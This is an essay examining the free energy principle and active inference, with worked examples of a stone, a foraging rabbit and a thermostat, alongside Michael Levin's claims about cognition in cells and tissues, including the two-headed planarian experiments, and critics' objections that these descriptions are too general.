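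Statisticians minimise F by shrinking the divergence, but here the divergence is zero from the start, so Friston and colleagues ask whether talk of inference is mere "teleological window-dressing". They answer that the equation for the most likely internal path, once it includes velocities and accelerations as well as positions, has the same form as a Bayesian filter, which engineers use to track a moving object from noisy measurements. This correspondence is mathematical and not just a loose analogy, but the internal path can match the output of a filter without the system containing a mechanism built for filtering.

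### A stone that encodes the weather

A stone lying in the open shows how little the derivation requires. Let η be the temperature of the air next to the stone, b the temperature of its surface and μ the temperature of its core, all in degrees above or below their long-run average. Suppose that the air typically strays 4 degrees from its average, the surface 2 degrees from the air, and the core 1 degree from the surface. With bell-curve distributions, the surprisal is, apart from a constant,

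I = η²/32 + (b − η)²/8 + (μ − b)²/2

No term contains both η and μ, and Da Costa proves that, for distributions of this kind, this is equivalent to the blanket condition. If Γ is 1 and there is no circulating flow, the core follows dμ/dt = −(μ − b) plus fluctuations. The core warms when the surface is hotter and cools when it is colder, which is Newton's law of cooling.

Now suppose the surface is 10 degrees above average. The most likely core temperature is also 10, but the most likely air temperature is only 8, because unusually hot air is rare and part of the surface's warmth is probably chance. The dictionary is therefore "multiply the core temperature by 0.8". By the definitions above, a core at 10 encodes the belief that the air is at 8, give or take about 1.8 degrees, which is the answer Bayes' rule gives.

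If the stone's core has reached only 8 degrees, it encodes an air temperature of 6.4 degrees, which is too low. This belief diverges from the correct one by 0.4 nats, and the surprisal of the stone's own state is 2 nats above its minimum for that surface temperature. As heat flows inward and the core warms to 10 degrees, the free energy F falls by 2.4 nats, so ordinary heat conduction fits the description of a system improving its beliefs.

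The multiplier of 0.8 depends on how variable the air is and is not stored anywhere in the stone. If the same stone lay where the air typically strays 8 degrees, the multiplier would be 0.94, although the stone's own equations would be the same. Ramstead and colleagues could accept this, since they treat the model as a property of the thing and its environment together. But then what a state encodes can change without any change in the thing that encodes it.

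Friston and colleagues point out that the same description holds if one swaps the labels "internal" and "external". In the example, air at 8 degrees then encodes the belief that the stone's core is at 10, so the air infers the stone as much as the reverse.

The example assumes detailed balance, which secures the blanket condition here, but sunshine and cold nights drive a real stone through cycles that may violate that assumption. Friston and colleagues also limit the straightforward use of their derivation to particles with more internal states and more active states than sensory states. They describe these as large particles with nontrivial internal dynamics. The stone with a single core temperature falls outside that limit, although it might not if it were described in finer detail.

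### Why defenders welcome the generality

Friston and colleagues call the free energy principle "so simple that it is (almost) tautological", and compare it to Hamilton's principle of least action. Hamilton's principle describes the path of a thrown ball as one for which a certain total, the action, does not change under small variations of the path. No measurement of a ball could refute this principle as mathematics. But once a physicist specifies the ball's mass and the forces on it, the principle predicts a trajectory that observation can show to be wrong. In the same way, Friston and colleagues hold that a researcher who proposes a particular generative model for an animal is proposing a theory that can fail.

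Ramstead and colleagues explain this using three levels. Dynamics describe how something moves, mechanics supply the equations that produce the movement, and a principle is mathematics from which scientists derive mechanics. On this view, critics who object that the free energy principle can't be falsified mistake a principle for a theory. Ramstead and colleagues acknowledge that the principle's own advocates encouraged this mistake by presenting it as a theory of the brain in early papers.

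The comparison with least action partly helps defenders of the free energy principle by showing that an unfalsifiable principle can be respectable. But physicists respect least action because the specific theories they built with it made accurate predictions, often with few adjustable parameters. The free energy principle needs a similar record from the theories built with it, since a tautology makes no predictions by itself.

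Ramstead and colleagues write that the free energy principle covers stones, at least over a suitable timescale, and that it fails only for objects with no structure or no environment. They also hold that no one can use it to draw a firm line between living and non-living systems, or between conscious and non-conscious ones. They call this "something of a boon".

Vitalists once explained life by an *élan vital*, a life-force that stones lacked. Ramstead and colleagues argue that insisting on a principled distinction between cognitive and non-cognitive systems revives this idea, because it implies that learning and perception follow different laws from those that govern a stone. They think cognition should turn out to be a more complicated version of what simpler systems do. If so, a good basic principle would contain nothing specific to cognition, and any theory that began with a special law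 for minds would be wrong from the start.

The argument works against special laws for minds, but most people who want to know what distinguishes minds are not asking for a special law. Physiologists distinguish a heart from a kidney by describing different arrangements of parts that do different things, without supposing that the two organs obey different physics. Someone can likewise accept that brains and stones obey the same fundamental laws and still want to know what arrangement makes a brain think. Ramstead and colleagues have to reply that other, more specific theories will explain this, with the principle as their common language.

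Ramstead and colleagues argue that an outside observer cannot meaningfully distinguish a system that performs inference from one that only looks as if it does, because the blanket hides the internal states. But the blanket is less of a barrier than this suggests. Neuroscientists routinely get past it with electrodes and scanners, as Friston's group accepts elsewhere, and a thermometer in a drilled hole would measure the temperature inside a stone.

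### Active particles and precise ones

If the principle alone does not separate a person from a stone, its defenders need further distinctions. *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022) classifies particles into kinds, each of which meets a condition that the preceding kind does not.

| Kind of particle | Added condition | What the mathematics then gives |
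|---|---|---|
| Inert | None; it has no active states | Internal states follow a Bayesian filter, but have no effect outside |
| Active | It has active states | Its inferences can show in what it does |
| Conservative | Random fluctuations in its own states are negligible | Action, too, descends variational free energy |
| Strange | Its actions reach its internal states only by way of its senses | Its beliefs cover its own actions |

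Friston and colleagues say that the distinction between inert and active particles rules out panpsychism, the view that everything has some form of mind. They argue that internal states can be detected only through active states, so any claim about mind must be confined to active particles. Their example of an inert particle is the interior of a black hole.

On this reading, the line does not exclude ordinary stones, although it was meant to rule out panpsychism. An active state is, by definition, a part of the boundary that the inside can change and the outside cannot change directly. A stone can be divided into a skin, a layer just beneath the skin and a core. The core can warm the layer beneath the skin, and the air reaches that layer only through the skin, so the layer is an active state and the stone is an active particle. The cell in the table above has the same arrangement, with filaments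 under its surface.

Conservative particles are those that noise barely affects. Small things such as molecules move erratically because of random collisions, while in large things the collisions average out. In their earlier derivation, Friston and colleagues call conservative particles "precise" and use this difference in noise to distinguish concierges from candle flames. A concierge responds to events reliably, so the concierge's paths have low entropy. They answer the objection that neurons are noisy by saying that the average over thousands of neurons is very steady.

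Reliability separates concierges from flames but not from planets, which are even more predictable. Friston and colleagues accept the comparison with planets up to a point, since they define precise particles as things that obey the classical laws of motion. They suggest that low noise also lets the circulating part of the flow dominate, which would give living things their rhythms, from brain waves to daily cycles and perhaps whole lives, but planets also move in cycles.

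### Expected free energy and planning

Simpler models of active inference only respond to the present, while others look ahead. Friston and colleagues describe a simulation of the simpler kind, in which a jointed arm makes movements that resemble handwriting without the agent comparing possible courses of action. The modellers gave the agent a generative model in which a series of points attracts its finger in turn. The agent predicts the sensations this would produce, and its muscles act to cancel the difference between predicted and actual sensations. One of its internal states is active on downstrokes but not upstrokes, both when the agent makes the movement and when it only watches it, much like the "mirror neurons" that neuroscientists have recorded.

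To choose among plans, an agent needs a score for futures that have not happened. Expected free energy, written G, is that score:

G(plan) = expected cost − expected information gain

A plan's G increases with the surprisal of the sensations the agent expects from it, so sensations typical of the agent add little. G decreases with information gain, the amount by which the agent expects the plan's results to change its beliefs. The agent chooses the plan with the lowest G.

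The rabbit has heard a rustle and believes, with probability 0.8, that there is a fox. It can stay in its burrow, at an expected cost of 1.0 nat, or put its head out, at an expected cost of 1.3. Staying teaches it nothing, so G is 1.0. Looking would settle the question, removing the 0.5 nats of uncertainty in a belief of 0.8 against 0.2, so G is 1.3 − 0.5 = 0.8. The rabbit looks because that gives the lower G. A second look would teach it nothing, so at the same expected costs G would be 1.3 for looking and 1.0 for staying, and the rabbit would stay. The same formula covers both curiosity and caution, without a separate rule about when to explore.

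A simulation of eye movements shows the same effect at a larger scale. The agent saw one small patch of a picture at a time and had to decide whether the picture showed an upright, inverted or rotated face. It made eight eye movements, each to the spot with the lowest expected free energy. It came to assign a high probability to the face being upright. Like people, it tended not to look back at a place it had just inspected. The modellers had supplied the three hypotheses in advance.

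Several older theories are special cases of G. Removing the information gain leaves the expected utility of economics and the reward of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error. Removing the costs leaves a statistical rule for designing informative experiments. A good part of the appeal of active inference comes from uniting these theories, and that doesn't depend on whether things like stones have beliefs.

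Friston and colleagues call expected free energy (G) and variational free energy (F) "fundamentally different kinds of functionals", because F sets an upper limit on a surprisal and G does not, so G is not simply F worked out in advance. They derive G by assuming a particle without noise. For such a particle, the surprisal of a course of action equals its G, so the most probable course of action is the one with the lowest G. Like the earlier results, this is an identity. It describes what the particle will most probably do, whether or not anything inside the particle compares alternatives.

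The cost term treats a system's typical states as its preferred ones, so, taken literally, it implies that an animal in constant pain prefers pain. Modellers avoid this by writing sensible preferences into the generative model themselves. The identity also holds for every conservative particle, and Friston and colleagues remark that one could argue that all large objects are conservative. If so, a stone also minimises expected free energy, and something else must distinguish it from an animal that plans.

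Friston and colleagues acknowledge a gap between the derivation and its use. The expected free energy, G, can also be written as the sum of risk and ambiguity, where ambiguity is the uncertainty that remains about sensations once their causes are known. For a noiseless particle, ambiguity is already at its minimum, so they call the term redundant for describing such particles. Modellers keep it in their simulations because it makes agents seek out clear information. They are then choosing the formula to make an agent behave well, not deriving it from the principle.

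### Strange particles

Friston and colleagues associate agency with what they call a strange particle, a name borrowed loosely from Douglas Hofstadter's "strange loop", a path through levels that leads back to where it began. In a strange particle, active states do not affect internal states directly. The particle's actions can be inferred only from their effects on its sensory states, so its belief, q(η, a), covers both external states and its own actions.

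Friston and colleagues illustrate this with a fish that an observer sees hunting for food. In the model, the fish merely believes that it moves through the water in a fortunate way that keeps bringing food to its mouth, and its muscles make that belief true. The fish could later learn which of its internal states go with which movements, and so discover that it has some control. Friston and colleagues think that a further kind of particle, one with beliefs about its own uncertainty, might recognise itself as the author of its actions.

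They connect strange particles with planning through the particle's prior beliefs about how it acts, which take the form of expected free energy. To an observer, the particle seems to look ahead and seek information. They describe this as a move from homeostasis, which corrects a disturbance after it happens, to allostasis, which prepares for one. How far ahead the particle looks depends on its generative model, and they say they have been "deliberately vague" about the timescale. A particle with a short horizon is something like a bacterium following a chemical trail, while a long horizon produces curiosity.

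### Whether the typology follows from the principle

Friston and colleagues define each kind of particle by adding a condition that the derivation had left open, so the kinds do not follow from the principle itself. Whether a thing has active states, how noisy it is, and whether its actions directly affect its interior all depend on how it is built. Once a thing meets the conditions for a kind, the theorems about that kind follow. Similarly, Euclid's axioms do not make a given triangle isosceles, but they do imply that if it is, two of its angles are equal.

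A defender can fairly say that all physics works this way. The added conditions would also make the typology testable. Friston and colleagues propose recording how a thing and its surroundings change over time, then using statistical model comparison to find which couplings are present. They suggest that such experiments might place molecules, mice and people in a hierarchy of sentience, by which they mean behaviour based on inference. They have tried a related method, which looks for nested Markov blankets, on brain-imaging data, and say it remains to be seen whether such methods will be useful.

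The added conditions also seem to be the wrong ones for distinguishing minds from other systems. In a household thermostat, the thermometer is the sensory state, the switch is the internal state and the boiler is the active state. The boiler affects the switch only by warming the room and thus the thermometer, so the thermostat appears to meet the coupling condition for a strange particle. Friston and colleagues grant thermostats a "weak sort of sentient behaviour", weak because they have a single degree of freedom with which to act on and represent the world.

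A person, then, differs from a thermostat in how rich their generative model is and how far into the future it extends. Neither the principle nor the four definitions determine these features, so researchers have to find them out for each organism by studying its behaviour and nervous system. Whatever active inference explains about minds in particular will come from that work.

Ramstead's recent assessment is more reserved than *On Bayesian Mechanics*. In the abstract for the University of Twente's *Philosophy Colloquium Lecture* (2026), which Ramstead was due to give on 17 September, Ramstead describes the principle as potentially very useful but adds that "in some respects, it has yet to live up to the hype". Advocates have presented it as an empirical principle, a mathematical theory of every thing, a metaphysics of mind and a theory of consciousness, and Ramstead finds it hard to see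 how all of these could be true at once. Ramstead also notes opponents' complaint that the principle yields explanations only after the data have been collected. The abstract does not specify which promises remain unmet, but Ramstead is one of the principle's leading advocates and three years earlier had presented its lack of claims about cognition as an advantage.

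## Mental terms applied from cells to societies

The free energy principle describes minds and stones with the same mathematics, so other theories are needed to tell them apart. The biologist Michael Levin, whose laboratory at Tufts University studies how animals build and repair their bodies, also wants one vocabulary for every level of life, but he takes it from psychology. He holds that words such as "goal", "memory" and "problem-solving" are useful for describing cells, organs and swarms as well as animals with brains. Levin and the philosopher Daniel Dennett defended this view in the essay "Cognition all the way down" (2020). Chris Fields, who often writes with Levin, also works on the thermodynamic cost of active inference.

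Levin (2022), in *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, allows a mental term only where it improves prediction and control, whereas a flame gives off heat whether or not anyone gains by measuring it. On his view, nobody should say that a thermos flask knows whether to keep its contents hot or cold, because no theory of thermos cognition does better than basic thermodynamics at predicting the flask's behaviour or helping to build a better one. Newton's laws predict the path of a stone released at the top of a hill, but predicting the path of a mouse released there requires a model of how it navigates and what it wants.

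### The intentional stance applied to cells

The test comes from Dennett, who held that having beliefs and desires amounts to being a system whose behaviour can be reliably predicted by assuming it has them and working out its best action. He called this strategy the intentional stance. For example, someone playing against a chess program could in principle predict its next move by tracing currents through the chip, but in practice the player assumes that the program "wants" to win and "knows" the rules, then works out its best move.

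Levin applies the stance to much simpler things, which requires a modest definition of a goal. *The Computational Boundary of a "Self"* (Levin, 2019) defines a goal as control engineers do, as the state that a feedback system works to reach and returns to after a disturbance. On this view, both a thermostat and the tissues of a tadpole have goals. Levin's laboratory produced tadpoles with their eyes, nostrils and jaws in the wrong places, and most still became largely normal frogs. The organs took routes that they never take in ordinary development, sometimes overshot and came back, and stopped once they formed a frog's face.

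Other cases look more like problem-solving. In cross-section, a newt's kidney tubule normally consists of eight to ten cells around a central opening. If experimenters make the cells larger, fewer of them form the tubule, and if the cells are enormous, a single cell bends around on itself and leaves an opening of the usual size. Barium, which blocks the channels that carry potassium through cell membranes, makes the heads of planarian flatworms burst, but the worms soon regrow heads that tolerate it, after changing the activity of relatively few genes. Planarians never encounter barium in nature, so they can't have evolved a specific response to it. Levin suggests that the cells may respond to it as they would to over-excitation, a kind of stress their ancestors did face.

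The evidence for societies is thinner. Levin's own experiments are on cells and tissues. For colonies, Levin relies on other researchers' work on termites, which repair a damaged nest together and, by some accounts, test hypotheses as they do so.

Levin also makes a general argument for extending mental vocabulary. Evolution and embryonic development are gradual, so no parent without "true" preferences ever had a child with them, and engineers can now build hybrids of living cells and machinery in almost any proportion. Levin concludes that there is no line between real cognition and "just physics", only differences of kind and degree. The premise is sound but does not establish the conclusion. Birds' wings evolved gradually from the forelimbs of animals that could not fly, so a gradual history does not imply that the ancestors had a little of the later ability. By Levin's own test, whether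 cells have a little cognition depends on what the term helps experimenters do.

### The cognitive light cone

If goals occur at every level, it should be possible to compare them. Levin proposes comparing systems by the size, in space and time, of the largest goal each can pursue. He calls this limit a "cognitive light cone", after the light cone in relativity, which contains the events that a signal could connect with a given point in space and time. The cognitive light cone extends to the most distant events that a system can represent and try to change, not to the limits of its senses. A person can see a distant galaxy but has no way of pursuing a goal there, so the galaxy lies outside that person's cone.

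Levin describes an agent by its "cognitive light cone", the range of space and time that its goals cover. A bacterium following a food gradient has a tiny cone, since it reacts to conditions at its own surface and remembers only moments. Levin gives a tick a slightly larger one. A dog remembers a great deal, but it cannot care about what will happen several miles away in two weeks. People plan decades ahead and sometimes work for the future of the whole planet. The cones are also nested. A swarm, its animals, and their organs, cells and chemical networks each have a cone, and their goals may conflict.

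Levin applies the idea to cancer. A healthy cell helps to maintain an organ over decades, far longer than many cells live. A cancer cell loses electrical contact with its neighbours and behaves like a single-celled organism, multiplying and moving to wherever conditions are best, even if this kills the body within a year. Levin describes the cancer cell as having a smaller self to look after, rather than as being more selfish. This suggests that cutting cells off from electrical signals should cause cancer and that restoring the signals should suppress it. In tadpoles, changing the voltage of one group of cells made normal pigment cells spread like a melanoma, with no genetic damage, and the opposite change in voltage kept human cancer genes from producing tumours.

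These results are striking, though a biologist who thought only about signals between cells could have predicted them too. The cone is still closer to a diagram than a measurement, because nobody has a procedure for calculating the dimensions of a tissue's cone from recordings. Levin calls the cone semi-quantitative, admits that it needs much more work, and notes that discovering the goals of an unfamiliar system is hard.

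### The axis of persuadability

Levin's second tool, the "axis of persuadability", ranks systems by the most efficient way to change what they do. A mechanical clock is at one end, because a person can change it only by altering its parts and so must understand it in some detail. A thermostat is next, because its owner has to know how to set the dial but not how the heating works. Animals are further along, because a trainer can teach them with rewards and punishments without knowing anything about their nerve cells. People are at the far end, because a good argument may change their plans and values.

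Levin illustrates the gains with pigeons that learn to tell videos of dancing from videos of martial arts. An experimenter could produce this behavior by wiring the brain, but would have to read the visual signals from individual neurons, classify the videos, and then drive other neurons to walk the bird to the right button. Training achieves the same result with food. Levin asks whether biologists are making the mistake of wiring systems they could train. Researchers usually try to change gene networks by editing genes, but computer models of these networks show several kinds of learning, including association of one stimulus with another. If real networks learn in the same ways, doctors might alter them with well-timed pulses of drugs.

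It is possible to attribute too much mind to a system or too little. Crediting a thermostat with hopes doesn't help anyone control it, while treating a pigeon as clockwork makes controlling it hopeless. The framework is thus less permissive than its slogan, "minds everywhere", suggests. But Levin is not entirely consistent, since he also holds in the same paper that a minimal goal-directedness runs through all of physics, which would seem to include the thermos.

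A system's place on the axis also depends on the people trying to control it. If they could easily and precisely control every neuron in a pigeon, wiring would rival training, although the pigeon would be no different. Levin accepts this and says that estimates of intelligence depend on the observer. These estimates also take no account of what a system is made of or where it came from. Figdor (2026), in *The 21st Century Mind-Body Problem*, likewise recognises many types of mind, but orders them in a hierarchy tied to evolutionary descent as well as to what works in the laboratory.

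### Worms that keep growing two heads

The best-known evidence for Levin's approach comes from planarians, which can regrow a whole body from a fragment. Every animal cell keeps a voltage across its membrane, and channels called gap junctions let neighbouring cells share their electrical state. In an ordinary planarian, the cells near the head are depolarised, meaning that their voltage is weaker than that of cells near the tail. Durant, Morokuma and colleagues tested whether this voltage pattern acts as a memory of the body's shape in *Long-Term, Stochastic Editing of Regenerative Anatomy via Targeting Endogenous Bioelectric Gradients* (2017).

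The researchers cut the heads and tails off genetically identical worms and kept the trunks in a solution of octanol, a drug that blocks gap junctions, for the first three days. Octanol washes out of the tissue within a day. After three weeks, they sorted the regrown worms by number of heads and cut them again. They then put most of the worms in plain water and some in a second drug, SCH-28080, which blocks an ion pump and strengthens the voltage across the cells' membranes.

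| Worms cut | Treatment after the cut | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | Octanol | 593 | 25% two-headed, 72% normal-looking |
| Two-headed | Water | 100 | 100% two-headed |
| Normal-looking after octanol | Water | 155 | 23% two-headed |
| Normal-looking after octanol | Octanol again | 439 | 24.5% two-headed |
| Two-headed | SCH-28080 | 102 | 34% one-headed |
| Two-headed | Solvent without the drug | 102 | 100% two-headed |
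| Normal-looking after octanol | SCH-28080 | 100 | 1% two-headed |

Untreated fragments of this size never grow two heads. The two-headed worms kept regrowing both heads through repeated cuts over several months, until they were too small to cut. The worms that SCH-28080 returned to one head stayed that way through at least four more rounds of cutting.

The third row is the most surprising. These worms had one head and one tail and looked ordinary under the microscope. Their brains, the activity of key head and tail genes and the distribution of their dividing stem cells matched those of untreated worms. Yet almost a quarter grew a second head when Durant and colleagues cut them up to eight weeks later. Unlike in untreated worms, a voltage-sensitive dye revealed a depolarised region at the tail end like the one at the head. The dye shows only the worm's outer layers, and the team analysed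 worms that went on to grow two heads. The comparison therefore links the electrical pattern to the altered state, but does not show that the pattern could be used to predict which normal-looking worms would grow a second head.

### What the word "memory" added

*On a Model of Pattern Regeneration Based on Cell Memory* shows why biologists use the word "memory". If an experimenter cuts both ends off a one-headed worm and a two-headed worm, the remaining pieces of trunk are from the same part of the body and have the same genes. Yet the first regrows one head and the second regrows two, so the trunks must differ in some lasting way.

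Durant and colleagues note that much of this was already known. Biologists had described two-headed planarians long ago, others had reversed the direction of regrowth with applied electric currents, and an earlier octanol study had found the two-headed form to be permanent. The researchers in that study assumed the drug had failed on the normal-looking worms, as Durant's team did at first. The team changed its approach when it asked whether those worms might carry a change that did not yet show. A person's memory can likewise lie unused until something prompts it, and here the prompt was a cut. The hypothesis that the worms store an electrical pattern also suggested that changing the voltage could rewrite it. Both ideas led to experiments that succeeded, though they could have failed.

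The team used a model that Fields created to arrive at the figure of 25 per cent, since the idea of memory does not imply any particular figure. In the model, a signal travelling from head to tail normally ensures that each wound grows the correct end. Octanol interrupts the signal, so the head and tail programmes compete at random at the rear wound. A worm that grows a tail there still has a depolarised region at that site, which keeps blocking the signal until the next cut. The signal is called a memory, but the model would work the same if it had another name.

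Levin has since said that viewing tissue as a collective intelligence "led to the discovery" that head number is reprogrammable. That may well be how the laboratory came by its ideas, but it does not show that others needed this view to reach them. An engineer who suspected a switch with two stable positions would also have cut the normal-looking worms again. Mechanistic thinking has produced new findings in the same laboratory too. Pietak, Bischof and colleagues (2019) built a computer model that explains which end grows a head under many different treatments, and tests of its new predictions showed that the nervous system helps determine which end does.

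Deer antlers provide a case closer to memory in the everyday sense. After a deer sheds an antler with a wounded branch, the antlers it grows in later years can have an extra tine where the wound was. Levin infers that cells in the scalp store the location for months. Here the tissue keeps a record of a particular event, whereas the worms only move from one stable body plan to another.

### Whether any attractor is a goal

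Critics can object that Levin has only renamed attractors as goals. An attractor is a state, or set of states, towards which a system moves from many starting points. The bottom of a bowl is an attractor for a marble. If returning to an end state after a disturbance is enough to have a goal, the marble has one too. Levin comes close to granting this when he says that mathematicians can model goals as attractors.

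Levin replies that mental terms are justified because they enable interventions. Moving the marble's resting place requires a new bowl, but turning a thermostat's dial changes where the temperature settles without altering the machinery. The planarian experiment is supposed to resemble turning the dial, because a few days of altered electrical contact gave the worms a lasting new body plan without changing their genes. Levin's laboratory also injected frog embryos with material that gave cells destined for the gut the voltage pattern of a future eye. The cells formed an eye, recruiting untreated neighbours, and the experimenters did not need to direct the steps.

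The difficulty is that a system with two attractors responds in the same way. Take a quantity x that changes according to

dx/dt = x − x³

It is stable at −1 and at 1. A brief push from −1 to 0.1 sends it on to 1, where it remains after the push ends. This involves no setpoint and no comparison with a target. *Bioelectric memory*, a modelling study of the voltages of frog and mammalian cells, describes such two-state circuits as memory elements and as "basins of attraction" in the same passage. A small trigger with a large, organised result is not decisive either. Geneticists can produce extra eyes in fruit flies by switching on a single gene, and few of them would describe this as persuasion.

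So the interventions show that a tissue has several stable outcomes and that an experimenter can choose among them without managing every cell. That is valuable, and "setpoint" is a fair word for such an outcome. This evidence supports roughly the place Levin provisionally gives regenerating tissue, alongside the thermostat and well below the pigeon.

Levin's framework contains stricter tests. One is whether a system can take a detour to reach a goal. A dog can get food behind a fence by first walking away from it, while a marble never climbs out of a hollow to reach a deeper one unless something shakes it. Another is whether tissue can be trained. If tissue learned to build a particular structure because experimenters rewarded it for steps in that direction, learning would explain something that attractors do not. In 2022 Levin listed this as an untested prediction, with work under way.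 A positive result would be much better evidence for cognition in tissue than the two-headed worms are.

### Levin's case against physicalism

Levin's experiments seem to extend mental vocabulary down to ion channels, and people who hope that physics will explain the mind often cite them. Levin himself now argues, in *Ingressing Minds* (2026), that work on newly engineered organisms supports "non-physicalist models of mind". These organisms have no history of natural selection to account for their abilities. Levin proposes that the abilities come from a structured, non-physical space of patterns, which enter, or "ingress" into, suitable bodies. Some patterns are static, like the truths of mathematics, and others are kinds of minds. On this hypothesis, mind relates to body as mathematical facts relate to physics, and machines can receive such patterns as well as living things.

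The subtitle of an earlier preprint of *Ingressing Minds* referred only to "Causal Patterns Beyond Genetics and Environment", and the published version added the word "non-physical". Levin is blunter in the Substack post *A Platonic Space background for questions in consciousness*, where people are the patterns themselves and not the bodies that receive them. Levin concedes there that such dualist models are out of favour, but points out that computer engineers rely on algorithms, which are not physical objects and yet control how electrons flow.

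Both comparisons are open to question. Arithmetic explains why seven sweets cannot be shared equally between two children without cutting one, but it does not move the sweets. Physicalists can accept such explanations without adding a second kind of cause. They can also accept algorithms, because a program runs only when the charges in a particular chip are arranged in a certain way, and a programmer changes what the computer does by rearranging them.

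The new theory does not invalidate the earlier experiments. Closer To Truth's *Levin's Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* describes the theory as compatible with the 2022 framework, and Levin wrote in 2022 that others could pursue the hypotheses about bioelectric networks without accepting that there are minds everywhere. Someone who thinks physics is sufficient can therefore still cite the two-headed worms, but can't claim Levin's support, because in the recorded talk *Intrinsic motivation in evolved engineered and hybrid systems* he calls standard reductive physicalism "quite insufficient" for either causation or explanation.

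The worm results do not favour the non-physical account either. One drug altered the worms' electrical state and shape, and another restored both in a third of them, as a physicalist would expect. Levin reports that a research programme based on the new theory has begun. Its results would favour the theory only if they differed from what the physics of the same bodies predicts.

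## The objection that these descriptions are too general

Levin refuses to credit a thermos flask with knowledge because doing so would not improve on what basic physics predicts about it. Critics of the free energy principle apply much the same test to a description that covers flasks, flames and people alike. *The myth of the Bayesian brain* gives the complaint to an invented critic: "If everything is doing Bayesian inference, the idea loses empirical bite." The argument behind it has three premises:

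1. The description holds of every system that persists.
2. An explanation of cognition has to show why one system thinks and another does not.
3. A description that holds of both systems cannot, by itself, show why they differ.

A thermodynamic description that also applies to things without minds cannot explain cognition on its own. For example, living things dissipate free energy, but burning candles do too.

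Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle*, argues that a theory of the human brain should help explain things like how curiosity works, what borderline personality disorder is, and what one part of the cortex signals to a region of the midbrain. The principle applies equally well to bacteria, which raise no comparable questions, and Byrnes concludes that it is "probably a bad starting point for understanding how human brains work".

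In *Making life & mind as clear as possible, but not clearer*, the neuroscientist Gomez-Marin distrusts any principle that accounts for both "nematode foraging and romantic love". Gomez-Marin adds that a theory covering both a shiitake mushroom and a beluga whale picks out what they share and leaves out the differences that matter.

Defenders now accept the first premise, as Ramstead and colleagues do when they include stones. Earlier versions of the principle were narrower. In *First principles in the life sciences*, the philosophers Colombo and Wright (2018) distinguish versions about brains, living things, and adaptive systems of any kind, including artefacts. They cite Friston and Stephan's comparison of an ordinary snowflake, which drifts until it melts, with an imaginary winged one that can fly back to colder air. Only the winged snowflake acts to preserve itself. That version separates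 things that act to preserve themselves from things that don't, but it puts bacteria and people in the same group.

Whether the second premise holds depends on what someone wants to know. Newton's law of gravitation applies equally to apples and moons, and nobody considers that a fault. But a biologist who asks what is specific to minds needs a description that distinguishes systems with minds from those without.

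### Four questions about a thermostat

Byrnes also argues that the inferential description is unhelpful even where it is true. A simple thermostat has a metal coil that moves with the temperature and switches on a heater when the room gets too cold. An advocate of active inference can say that the thermostat "predicts" a constant temperature and makes the prediction come true. Byrnes asks what happens if the coil is sticky, if two thermostats control one heater through an AND or OR connection, or if the heater can start only once an hour.

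Byrnes leaves the answers to the reader, who can find them quickly by thinking of the thermostat as a feedback system. Suppose the thermostat is set to 20 °C, and the room warms by 4 °C an hour with the heater on and cools by 2 °C an hour with it off.

| Change | What the room does |
|---|---|
| The coil sticks, so the switch moves one degree late | Swings between 19 and 21 °C, with 30 minutes of heating and 60 of cooling |
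| Thermostats set to 18 and 21 °C, joined by AND | Stays near 18 °C, because the heater runs only when both call for heat |
| The same thermostats, joined by OR | Stays near 21 °C, because either can start the heater |
| The heater can start only once an hour | Settles into a swing between about 18.7 and 20 °C, with 20 minutes of heating and 40 of cooling |

A thermostat can be modeled as an agent with a firm belief that the room is at 20 °C. Its variational free energy grows with the square of the gap between that belief and the reading, and turning on the heater reduces the gap whenever the reading is below 20 °C. This model reproduces the behavior of an ordinary thermostat, but each of Byrnes's changes creates a problem for it.

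With the sticky coil, the model wrongly predicts that the heater will start at 20 °C. A modeller can fix this by adding an expectation that the switch will stay where it is, strong enough to outweigh any error smaller than one degree, but the one-degree figure comes from examining the coil.

With two thermostats, the agent has two beliefs, 18 and 21 °C. Modellers usually combine two equally confident beliefs of this kind by multiplying their probability curves, which puts the peak at 19.5 °C. Neither AND nor OR wiring holds the room at that temperature. The modeller can instead work out from the wiring which single belief to give the pair, 18 °C for AND or 21 °C for OR.

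The heater that cannot restart for an hour is the most instructive case, because treating the thermostat as an agent that predicts gives the wrong answer about what it will do. An agent that planned ahead would keep heating past 20 °C, knowing that it could not restart the heater for an hour. The room would then swing between about 19.3 and 20.7 °C and stay closer to its target on average. A thermostat just switches the heater off at 20 °C.

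Byrnes bets that even the people who worked out the equations for treating such devices as active inference would answer these questions by thinking about feedback. The worked answers support him, because each repair takes a fact from the feedback analysis and adds it to the agent's beliefs.

Leventov (2023), in *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle*, objects that control theory works well for devices that engineers design but gives a very incomplete picture of brains, which nobody designed. This is a fair limit on the thermostat example, since Byrnes's questions are easy because the wiring is known. A scientist studying an animal whose wiring is unknown may learn more by guessing what it believes and testing the guess. That would be a reason to use inferential models of animals, but it would not make the thermostat's "beliefs" any more informative.

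### The Watt governor as an agent

James Watt's steam engines used a governor to hold their speed steady. As the engine turns faster, two heavy balls on hinged arms swing outwards, and the arms close the steam valve. In the 1990s the philosopher Tim van Gelder made the governor a standard example of control without representation, because it works without measuring the speed, comparing it with a target and calculating a response.

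Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg (2020), in *Predictions in the eye of the beholder*, deliberately described this device as active inference. The usual engineering account of the engine starts from

I dω/dt = k cos ψ − G

Here ω is the engine's speed and ψ is the angle of the arms from the vertical. I measures how hard it is to change the speed of the flywheel, k relates the height of the balls to the engine's turning force, and G is the load. The speed is constant when the arms are at the angle ψ₀ for which k cos ψ₀ = G. Near that angle,

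dω/dt ≈ −(k/I) sin ψ₀ × (ψ − ψ₀)

so the engine slows down when the arms are too high and speeds up when they are too low.

To get the same equation from inference, Baltieri and colleagues imagine an agent that observes ψ. Its generative model treats the observation as a hidden state plus noise, and assumes that the hidden state returns to ψ₀ at a rate α. If μ is the agent's estimate of the hidden state and μ′ its estimate of how fast that state is changing, then, apart from a constant,

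F ≈ ½[π_z(ψ − μ)² + π_w(μ′ + α(μ − ψ₀))²]

The two precisions, π_z and π_w, express how far the agent trusts its observations and its assumption about the hidden state. To complete the derivation, the modellers make α very large, so the estimate μ jumps to ψ₀ and stays there. They also set π_z to k/I and the effect of action on the angle to sin ψ₀. The action that reduces F then follows exactly the engineers' equation for the change in engine speed.

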